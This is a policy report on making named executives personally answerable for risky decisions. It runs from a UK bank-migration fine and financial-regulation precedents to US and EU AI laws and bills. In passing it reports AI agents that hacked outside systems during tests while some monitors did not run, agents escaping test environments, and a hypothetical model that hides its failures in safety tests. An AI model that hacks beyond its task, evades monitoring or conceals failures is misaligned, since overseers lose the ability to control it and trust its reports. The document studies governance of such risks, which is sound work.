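TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, used to run on computer systems supplied by its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, designed and managed the move. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, describes his failings in its *Final Notice* (2023).

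Abarca was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that was building the platform. He had run its Spanish arm before joining TSB. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, none of which had a contract with TSB for this work.

Abarca had the influence to stop the project. He used it once, in September 2017, when he was instrumental in postponing the move that TSB had planned for November. But the new plan soon fell behind too. The few services that TSB had moved early, including its mobile app and cash machines, kept having problems. In October the bank's risk officer told the board that TSB still could not understand the risks it was taking on through SABIS and its subcontractors.

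On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it expected the platform to be ready by 19 April, although some tests were unfinished. Three of its four most critical subcontractors had confirmed they were ready, and the fourth did so on 10 April. TSB's board met that day to decide whether to give Lloyds notice, which would end TSB's option to keep a copy of the old system.

Nearly all of these assurances came with a list of tasks or tests still to finish. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or find out whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' claims. On 17 April he signed a statement that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." His statement was included in the 972-page recommendation to go ahead, but SABIS's letter was not in any of the board's papers.

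TSB moved its customers that weekend, and its online, mobile and telephone banking began to fail almost immediately. By then it was practically impossible to go back to Lloyds. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

The PRA fined Abarca for relying on SABIS's assurances without checking them. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it did not fine him simply because the migration failed. If he had read the subcontractors' confirmations, asked which tests remained and shown the board the answers, he would have had a good defence even if the platform had still failed.

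That standard would suit an AI launch. Suppose a developer's head of research certifies a model as safe because an outside laboratory has written that it expects the last tests to go well. A regulator could quickly establish that she had relied on a prediction rather than completed tests.

The PRA based the fine on Abarca's income, which was £777,357 in the last tax year before the failure. It took 15 per cent of this, £116,600, to reflect the seriousness of the breach, and decided it did not need to increase the amount to deter other managers. Abarca got a 30 per cent discount for settling early, so he paid £81,620, about 38 days' gross pay, five years after the migration. According to the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, had already fined TSB £48.65 million. That is almost 600 times as much, but a bank's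 fine comes out of its shareholders' money.

### How often regulators punish anyone

Abarca's case is unusual. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* reported in May 2026 that regulators had brought no case under the duty of responsibility (the PRA had used the overlapping conduct rule against Abarca) and that the regime had not noticeably increased action against individuals.

Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, is the best-known senior manager to face a penalty, but neither of his two penalties was for letting a bank take too much risk. Regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. The FCA later banned him from senior posts in the industry for misleading it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

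A small number of penalties could mean that the threat makes managers behave, or that managers have little to fear. Surveys support the first explanation. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime, the great majority of firms surveyed said that it had improved people's behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. The regime's effect on risk is also hard to separate from that of the tougher rules on banks' capital and bonuses introduced in the same years.

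An older natural experiment gives better evidence about personal liability in general. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws had protected a wife's assets from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the laws changed. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

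These bankers did respond to personal liability, but their liability was far harsher than anything Abarca faced. They could lose much of their families' wealth, and creditors did not have to show that the bankers had failed to take reasonable steps.

Britain is now reducing the burden its regime places on firms. In July 2025 the government and the regulators began consulting on reforms intended to halve it. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), most of the 58 respondents wanted to remove certification from statute, and several called the annual certificate a formality. A small minority thought certification kept staff below the top level accountable. Most of the pressure for change came from firms that pay for the paperwork, so their view that it achieves little is weak evidence.

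The first changes, in April 2026, mostly relaxed deadlines and removed duplication. The FCA (2026) expected them to cut the number of certification roles by about 15 per cent. In October the regulators proposed to abolish certification and to let banks fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. According to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), the PRA would receive about 43 per cent fewer applications, though chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need approval.

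National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* lists the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee among the posts that would move to notification. People in these posts are supposed to catch other managers' mistakes, and the change would make it easier for a bank to appoint someone undemanding if it wanted to. The people appointed would still be senior managers and could face penalties. The regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk and hope to publish final rules by the end of June 2027.

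### Answering for an AI system

British regulators considered creating a separate senior manager role for AI but decided against it. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) explains that the manager responsible for a bank's lending is also responsible for any AI used in it, even if nobody assigned her that responsibility. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a retail finance study commissioned by the FCA's board, considered whether this arrangement will still work as AI systems do more by themselves.

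Mills sorted uses of AI into five levels by what the human does. He found that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three, where a person uses the AI as a tool, works alongside it, or considers its recommendation and then decides. At the fourth level, the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it, which makes oversight harder. At the fifth, the AI acts within set limits while people watch the results. The named manager is still accountable, but she may struggle to show that she had meaningful control.

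OpenAI's agents were at roughly the fifth level when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. A regulator applying the British standard could ask whether a manager had set limits on the agents, checked that the monitors were running and put someone on duty who could stop the test. It would not have to decide whether she could have predicted the attack. Some monitors did not run, so she would have struggled to answer. But the British regime would not have applied to her, because it covers banks and other financial firms that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

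The Mills Review also claims that personal accountability could help in a technological arms race, where a company may treat fines as a "priced risk" and carry on. Mills gave no evidence that it has. The firms he consulted wanted to keep the regime but asked for clearer guidance on which steps count as reasonable. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected a publication on good and poor practice later in 2026. Such guidance would help careful managers, but it would also show careless ones the least they could do without being penalised.

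### Signing the accounts

American law makes executives personally sign off on financial reports, which are easier to check than an AI model. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the act, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no important falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also take responsibility for the internal controls that produced the figures. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the act was wilful.

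Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud there, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Researchers have found that companies changed their behaviour after the Act, though not always for the better. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) compared two ways companies reach a profit target. They can adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or they can change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. After 2002 companies adjusted estimates less and changed the business more, which may cost shareholders more but is much harder to prosecute.

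An AI developer could respond in the same way to a penalty for false safety reports. Its reports might become more accurate while it ran fewer tests that could produce bad news. A law that punished false reports would therefore also have to specify which tests to run.

Executives' signatures certifying company accounts may not have told investors much. In 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered executives at more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that share prices reacted about the same way whether or not the executives certified on time. Investors seem to have known already which accounts to distrust. Studies of the Act as a whole cannot isolate the effect of certification, because Congress also tightened the rules on auditors and internal controls.

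### Punishment without proof of intent

Food and drug law avoids the problem of proving knowledge. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can commit a crime by failing to prevent a violation she had the authority to prevent, even if she knew nothing about it.

The Supreme Court established the responsible corporate officer doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged drugs under its own label and shipped some that were adulterated or mislabelled. The court upheld his conviction under a law that did not require prosecutors to show that he knew about the violations. It reasoned that an executive is better placed to prevent the danger than a customer who cannot inspect the drug.

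*United States v. Park* (1975) tested the doctrine on a much larger company. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff and learned that a vice-president was dealing with it, but the inspectors came back months later and found rodents again. Park was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to fix the problem and had relied on a system he had reason to doubt. It allowed a defence for an executive who was "powerless" to prevent the violation.

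The penalties have sometimes been heavier since then. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Each pleaded guilty and was sentenced to three months in prison, though the government did not claim they knew the eggs were contaminated. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, over one judge's dissent. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty under the doctrine and paid $34.5 million between them. The government then barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, although an appeals court later told it to justify the length of the exclusion.

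Prosecutors seldom use the doctrine, and nobody has reliably measured how much safer it makes food or drugs. But it places liability on the people with the power to prevent harm. In the earlier example of the model that hides its failures, the head of safety could say that she was powerless to stop the launch, while the chief executive could not. The doctrine also applies only when there is an underlying offence. Selling contaminated eggs is already a crime, but releasing a dangerous model usually isn't, so lawmakers would have to define an offence before AI executives could face criminal penalties for it.

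### What an early launch is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large a penalty would have to be to deter an executive from launching a model too early. Suppose she can launch on Monday and receive a $200,000 bonus for being on time, or spend three months fixing the model and lose the bonus. Launching on Monday adds two percentage points to the chance of serious harm. If the harm occurs, there is a 25 per cent chance that a regulator penalises her.

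The manager's expected cost is the added probability of harm, times the probability of a sanction if harm occurs, times the size of the sanction. For a $500,000 fine, that is 0.02 × 0.25 × $500,000, or $2,500. The fine would have to be $40 million for her expected cost to equal the $200,000 bonus.

Other penalties cost her more. Suppose the company holds back $5 million of her pay for several years and cancels it if the regulator finds her at fault. Suppose also that a ban from the industry would cost her $2 million a year for ten years.

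| Penalty | What she would lose | Expected cost of launching on time |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| Cancelled pay | $5 million | $25,000 |
| Ban | $20 million | $100,000 |
| All three | $25.5 million | $127,500 |

All three together still come to less than the bonus. If the chance of a sanction doubled to 50 per cent, the total would be $255,000 and she would do better to wait. Doubling every penalty would give the same total, but there is a limit to what a person can lose. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime also found more evidence that offenders respond to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of a sentence. That research mostly concerned ordinary crime, but it suggests that an AI regulator should hire more investigators before it asks for larger fines.

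The executive would also act on her own estimate of the danger. If she thinks launching adds only 0.1 per cent to the chance of harm, every expected cost in the table falls to a twentieth of the figure shown. Confident people run many technology companies, so their own estimates of the danger could matter more than the size of the penalties.

Deferred pay deters more strongly if the company must cancel it after any serious harm, without waiting for a finding of fault. Its expected cost then rises from $25,000 to $100,000. American stock exchanges already apply a similar rule to accounting. A listed company that corrects a significant error in its accounts must recover any bonuses from the previous three years that its executives earned only because of the error, even if they were blameless. Anthropic has been subject to this rule since it listed on Nasdaq, but the rule covers errors in its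 profits, not dangerous models.

Experimental evidence partly supports deferred pay. In a 2018 Bank of England study, Qun Harris, Analise Mercieca and colleagues had volunteers choose between investments under different bonus schemes. The threat of losing a bonus after bad results made people more cautious, but the effect weakened when they had to reach a performance target to earn one. A developer that rewards executives for meeting launch dates would be setting such a target. Deferral must also last long enough for harm to appear. In October 2025, British regulators cut the period for the most senior bankers from up to eight years to four.

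The result changes if the executive owns a large part of the company. Suppose she has $20 billion in shares, about what each of Anthropic's founders held at the offer price. If an on-time launch raises the share price by 0.1 per cent, she gains $20 million, and an expected penalty of $127,500 is trivial. But if a disaster would permanently cut the share price by 30 per cent, her expected loss is 0.02 × 0.30 × $20 billion, or $120 million, and she would delay the launch even without a regulator.

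Leaving penalties aside, the size of her stake does not affect her choice. With these numbers, launching on time is more profitable for her whenever a disaster would cut the share price by less than 5 per cent, whether she owns $20 million or $20 billion of shares. Her choice depends on how much of the harm the company would pay for. A developer might have to compensate a business that its agents had attacked, but its share price might not move at all if its model helped thousands of unknown criminals commit slightly better frauds.

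Shares give a senior manager no further financial reason to avoid harm beyond the point where the company is worth nothing, so she would lose no more on them from a disaster that killed a million people than from one that only bankrupted the company. She could also sell before the harm appeared, unless she had to hold her shares for several years.

A ban might affect a founder more than the table indicates. She would hardly notice the lost salary, but she would lose control of the company and her part in building what she may consider the most important technology in history. Those losses are hard to price, and they may be what she would fear most.

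### Defensive decisions and scapegoats

Penalties large enough to change behaviour can also make people too cautious. Doctors are the best-studied case. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) found that when American states limited malpractice liability, hospitals spent 5 to 9 per cent less on elderly patients with serious heart disease, who did about as well as before. Some of the earlier treatment had apparently done more to protect doctors from lawsuits than to help patients. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies cut back on research and investment and kept more cash, compared with British and Canadian ones.

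At a frontier developer, the rule would be meant to make executives somewhat more cautious, because the people a model might harm have no say in its launch. But that caution could also delay a model that might have helped researchers find a drug sooner, and nobody would punish the executive for the harm to patients who had to wait. Managers may also protect themselves with paperwork that makes nobody safer. TSB's board, for example, had 972 pages recommending the migration but had not seen a letter that might have worried it.

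Abarca ran TSB's migration programme, answered for the supplier and had the influence to delay the migration, so he was in a very different position from a head of safety whom the chief executive can overrule. He could still look like a scapegoat, because he is the only person involved who is known to have paid a fine. TSB's board oversaw the migration, its risk and audit departments gave opinions on it, outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports, and other executives signed statements that their own departments were ready. The more reasonable complaint is that the directors who relied on one paragraph from him paid nothing.

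In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of covering up a data breach while the company was under federal investigation. The judge who sentenced him to probation remarked that Travis Kalanick, who was chief executive at the time and knew about the breach, seemed just as culpable. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick. A statement of responsibilities written in advance would make it harder for a chief executive to shift blame to subordinates, provided the regulator checks that the people named in it have the power to decide. Some respondents to the UK government warned that cutting the number of senior roles could give too much responsibility to the people in the remaining ones.

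The evidence that penalties scare good candidates away is weaker. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang (2009) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies paid their directors more and spent more on insuring them, which suggests that people still took the job but wanted more for it. Frontier developers could easily afford that. British firms mostly complained to the government about delays and paperwork. Penalties could deter more candidates from posts such as head of safety, unless the rule penalised only people with the power to stop an unsafe decision.

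A more serious risk is that a manager who can be penalised for ignoring warnings may prefer not to receive any. The British rule partly deals with this, because failing to ask can itself be a breach, as it was in Abarca's case. Junior staff also need a reason to report problems. American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. An AI law could offer the same protection to an engineer who reports that he left a test connected to the internet, and still penalise a manager who read his report and let the test run.

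## What do AI laws and bills ask of named people?

AI laws so far require very little of named people. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers put the duties and fines on the company. The European Union's code of practice makes developers divide responsibility for severe risks among particular executives, but it sets no personal penalties and gives none of them a veto. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed prison terms for individuals in a bill that has little chance of passing. Earlier state bills would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of safety, but legislators dropped that clause.

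### The clause that disappeared

California came closest to assigning safety duties to individuals in 2024, with Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a very large model and to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring that staff and contractors followed it. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have signed a yearly statement of compliance. Under an early version, a false statement could have been perjury. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties after the industry objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

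Like the head of safety in the earlier example, the designated person could not have held back a model. With the clause, investigators would at least have known whom to question first about a decision such as the restart of OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, a year after the veto. Its main duties fall on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. A developer could meet this requirement by naming an officer or describing a committee. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the company for each violation.

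The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but lets them choose who decides whether an event is an incident. OpenAI's staff got a similar judgement wrong in May 2026.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The final act, which takes effect in January 2027, omits the ban on risky releases and requires governance practices instead of designated people. Its maximum fines, again for the company, fell from $30 million to $3 million.

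Illinois became the third state to enact a law of this type with Senate Bill 315. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the state laws necessary but says they don't guarantee an adequate framework. Developers can also revise their commitments at will. California has since added two laws on audits and independent safety assessments, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

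ARI would restore the lost clause in a federal law. Each developer would name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework, which would have to meet minimum federal standards. An officer who objected to a launch could then cite a rule the company had not written. But the officer's job, as ARI describes it, is to run the framework and does not include approving or refusing a launch.

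### Europe's division of responsibility

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further than any American law in dividing responsibility among specific posts. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on responsibility, and Meta refused to sign.

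Commitment 8 of that chapter requires a developer to assign four jobs:

- The board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and may not also run research or products.
- An internal auditor or similar person checks that the system works.

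Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. That would help a chief risk officer who lacked computing power for safety tests. Because the second and third jobs are separate, a head of research cannot be the only executive checking her own work.

But the chief executive can still overrule or dismiss the risk officer. British regulators can fine or ban a careless bank manager, but under the AI Act the European Commission can fine only the developer, by up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026, but the developer decides how far its executives bear the consequences.

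### Speaking up and refusing

California's Senate Bill 53 protects some staff who report dangers. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

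This protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The test engineer who found on Saturday that a model hides its failures would qualify. A colleague in sales who saw an alarming email probably would not, although California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of the law.

Ordinary employment law protects the engineer more than the AI laws do if he refuses to help with Monday's launch. California forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in breaking a statute. If the developer's framework rules out launching a model that has failed its safety tests, the launch would breach Senate Bill 53, so the company could not lawfully dismiss him for refusing. He loses that argument if the framework is vague, and the developer can also change the framework, provided it publishes the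 new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's Labor Law gives an engineer stronger protection. It covers an employee who refuses to take part in something he reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no law forbids it. Although the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, an engineer at a New York office can rely on this older law. But OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, where most of the important decisions are presumably made.

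Europe's code also commits developers not to retaliate against people who report severe risks to the authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect staff across the United States who report AI security failures. None of these rules would delay the launch, because the company could give the engineer's task to someone else and argue about his rights later.

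### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking or reaching other systems in unintended ways. Under the accord, an internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board receives both teams' findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

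The accord creates no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Executives signed it, but it sets no penalty for them or their companies. Trump called it "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

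The companies have since agreed on dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

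These commitments could matter more in court than at the White House. If an auditor tells a board committee that agents keep escaping from test environments, the warning will be in the company's formal records, and shareholders will find it easier to sue a director who consciously ignores it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives the public, which might include falsely claiming to follow the accord. Both routes depend on the company appointing an auditor as promised, or at least claiming that it has.

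The committee's power will also depend on who can remove its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could vote out any director who insisted on an expensive repair.

### Prison for whom?

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human abilities in most fields or could overpower humanity, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

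The threat of prison would apply to anyone who violated the ban or the pause, including an engineer following orders. That would give the engineer a strong reason to refuse, and the company would struggle to find a replacement willing to take the risk. However, a developer may learn how capable a model is only after training it, so prosecutors would have to establish when each person knew that the model exceeded the legal limit. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill, but describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

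On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a narrower bill on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already punishes hacking. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) argues that a company could already face liability under the existing act if it deliberately disabled a model's guardrails and left it connected to outside networks, because one provision covers damage caused recklessly. But the same provision requires intentional access to the computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

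The new bill would fill that gap, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators or developers from committing such an offence.

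Murphy said the bill would make "the heads of big AI companies" develop responsibly "or face prison time". His description goes further than the reported provisions, which apply to developers and operators and don't single out executives. Hawley described his plan as one to "make the corporations liable", and MeriTalk reported that it would let prosecutors charge companies that failed to create safeguards. Most developers are companies, which a court can fine but not imprison. Prosecutors could charge an executive, as they can under other criminal laws, but they would have to prove that she personally took part in the offence. An operator may well be an individual, so the bill could expose a worker who starts a reckless agent more directly than the chief executive of the company that built it.

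OpenAI's July tests show how the developer's duty might work. The company knew that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing whether they could. A prosecutor would concentrate on the safeguards, including the monitors that did not run. That might be enough to convict the company. To convict whoever approved the restart, the prosecutor would also need to identify that person and show what she had been told.

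Individuals can face civil claims under existing law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that other states will closely watch Florida's suit against Sam Altman.

### Bills that let the government stop a model

Other federal proposals would give officials or judges the power to stop a model. In September, Senate negotiators including the majority leader, John Thune, were discussing a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. The duty would fall on companies, and the plan might stop states from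 enforcing some of their own AI laws.

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. It would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would review the developers regularly and notify the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that only the department could seek to stop a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would cause more than $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

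Those thresholds are nearly the same as the ones in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. They would work better for stopping a dangerous launch than for stopping a test that is going wrong. In late June, OpenAI's staff did not think their test was worth stopping, so they could hardly have shown a judge that it posed a billion-dollar threat. The hearing might also take longer than the attack. Under Anthropic's draft, whoever was on duty would be left to handle the first hours of the attack.

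ARI's proposal would let the government act faster. Senior federal officials in offices named by Congress could order an immediate halt to development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, some official already has a form of stop authority, but the public cannot tell who that official is or what would justify blocking a release.

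A more modest House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) presents it as a response to the summer's hacks. Violations could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Lieu's office. The bill would ensure that developers had these controls, but someone would still need the authority and courage to use them.

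None of these federal bills seems to have reached a floor vote by early December 2026. The Senate negotiators had not announced an agreed text, and Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft on 5 November. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so even a bill that passed Congress might not survive a veto.

### The case for leaving individuals out

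Many proposals deliberately target companies. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill covers an event, or a year of events, in which an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, badly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys $1 billion of property. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that their model had acted on its own. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

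One reason to hold the company strictly liable is that it might be able to pay for a billion dollars of damage, which no head of research could. Another is that individual fault is hard to prove. Victims cannot see what happened inside a laboratory, and even a prosecutor may struggle to separate one person's fault from the decisions of many colleagues. Under strict liability, victims have to show only that the model caused the harm, which can still be difficult but doesn't require establishing who knew what and when.

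Company liability also lets the developer decide who should be responsible for what. A legislature that wrote job titles into law might pick the wrong ones, or give a powerful chief executive someone convenient to blame. If the company must pay for every disaster, its directors have a reason to find the dangerous decisions and reward the people who make them carefully. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the company. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that legal experts had discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance and share the cost of a very large accident.

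A company's losses may not deter the person whose decisions cause them. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in 1993 that the worst a company can usually do to a careless employee is dismiss her and stop paying her. If she could cause far more harm than her job is worth to her, it may make sense for the state to punish her as well. Most people with authority over a frontier model could cause that much harm, and a founder who controls the board need not fear dismissal.

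The model bill also doesn't cover smaller failures. The logistics company in the earlier example lost $40 million, well short of the threshold, so it would still have to prove negligence. The Hugging Face attack would probably fall short too, although it was the clearest warning the industry had received. Other proposals cover smaller harms. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, so people could sue over a defective design without a catastrophe. California's AB 316 already stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. The article also calls for criminal prosecution of executives, on the theory that fear of jail would produce "some very rapid and effective controls".

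Company liability is the better way to compensate victims, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would leave other claims in place, so a legislature could still make individuals answerable too. But company liability helps much less when AI agents have already escaped and a duty engineer must decide whether to stop a test. She needs permission to act immediately, which a rule about who pays afterwards doesn't give her.

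The main instruments compare as follows. "None reported" means that published accounts of a proposal mention no such term.

| Instrument | Who has the duty | Personal sanction | Stop authority | Protection for refusal or whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The developer, with designated senior personnel | None in the final version | A court, if the attorney general sued; the developer had to be able to shut a model down | Whistleblowing |
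| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer | None | None | Whistleblowing by safety staff; general law protects refusal to break a statute |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | None | None | None of its own; general law protects both |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer, which assigns risks to executives | None | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Whistleblowing |
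| White House Accord (voluntary) | The company, its internal team and a board committee | None | None | None reported |
| Hawley-Murphy bill (proposed) | Developers and operators of agents | Prison for company heads, according to Murphy; reported terms don't single them out | A court, if an attorney general sues | None reported |
| Senate duty of care (under discussion) | The developer | None reported | Possibly the government, through federal courts | None reported |
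| Anthropic's draft (private) | The developer | None reported | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Whistleblowing |
| Sanders-Casar bill (proposed) | Any person or company | Up to 20 years in prison | A new federal department, which must approve deployment | None reported |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | The developer | None | None | None reported |

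## What would a rule for frontier developers contain, and could it work?

A rule for frontier developers would have to name the person responsible for a dangerous decision before it is made, protect her if she refuses, and let someone outside the company support her. None of the main laws and bills does all three. Such a rule could work fairly well for tests, network access and incident reports, because a regulator can already write down what a careful developer does. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Under this rule, Australia would probably have received a warning almost four weeks sooner, but the breach might still have happened.

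### *Who Can Say No?*

In their October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to state publicly who inside the company can stop a model, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI systems build their successors faster than anyone can check them.

They define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that ability. An agent's shutdown switch is only part of control, because somebody must also have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it.

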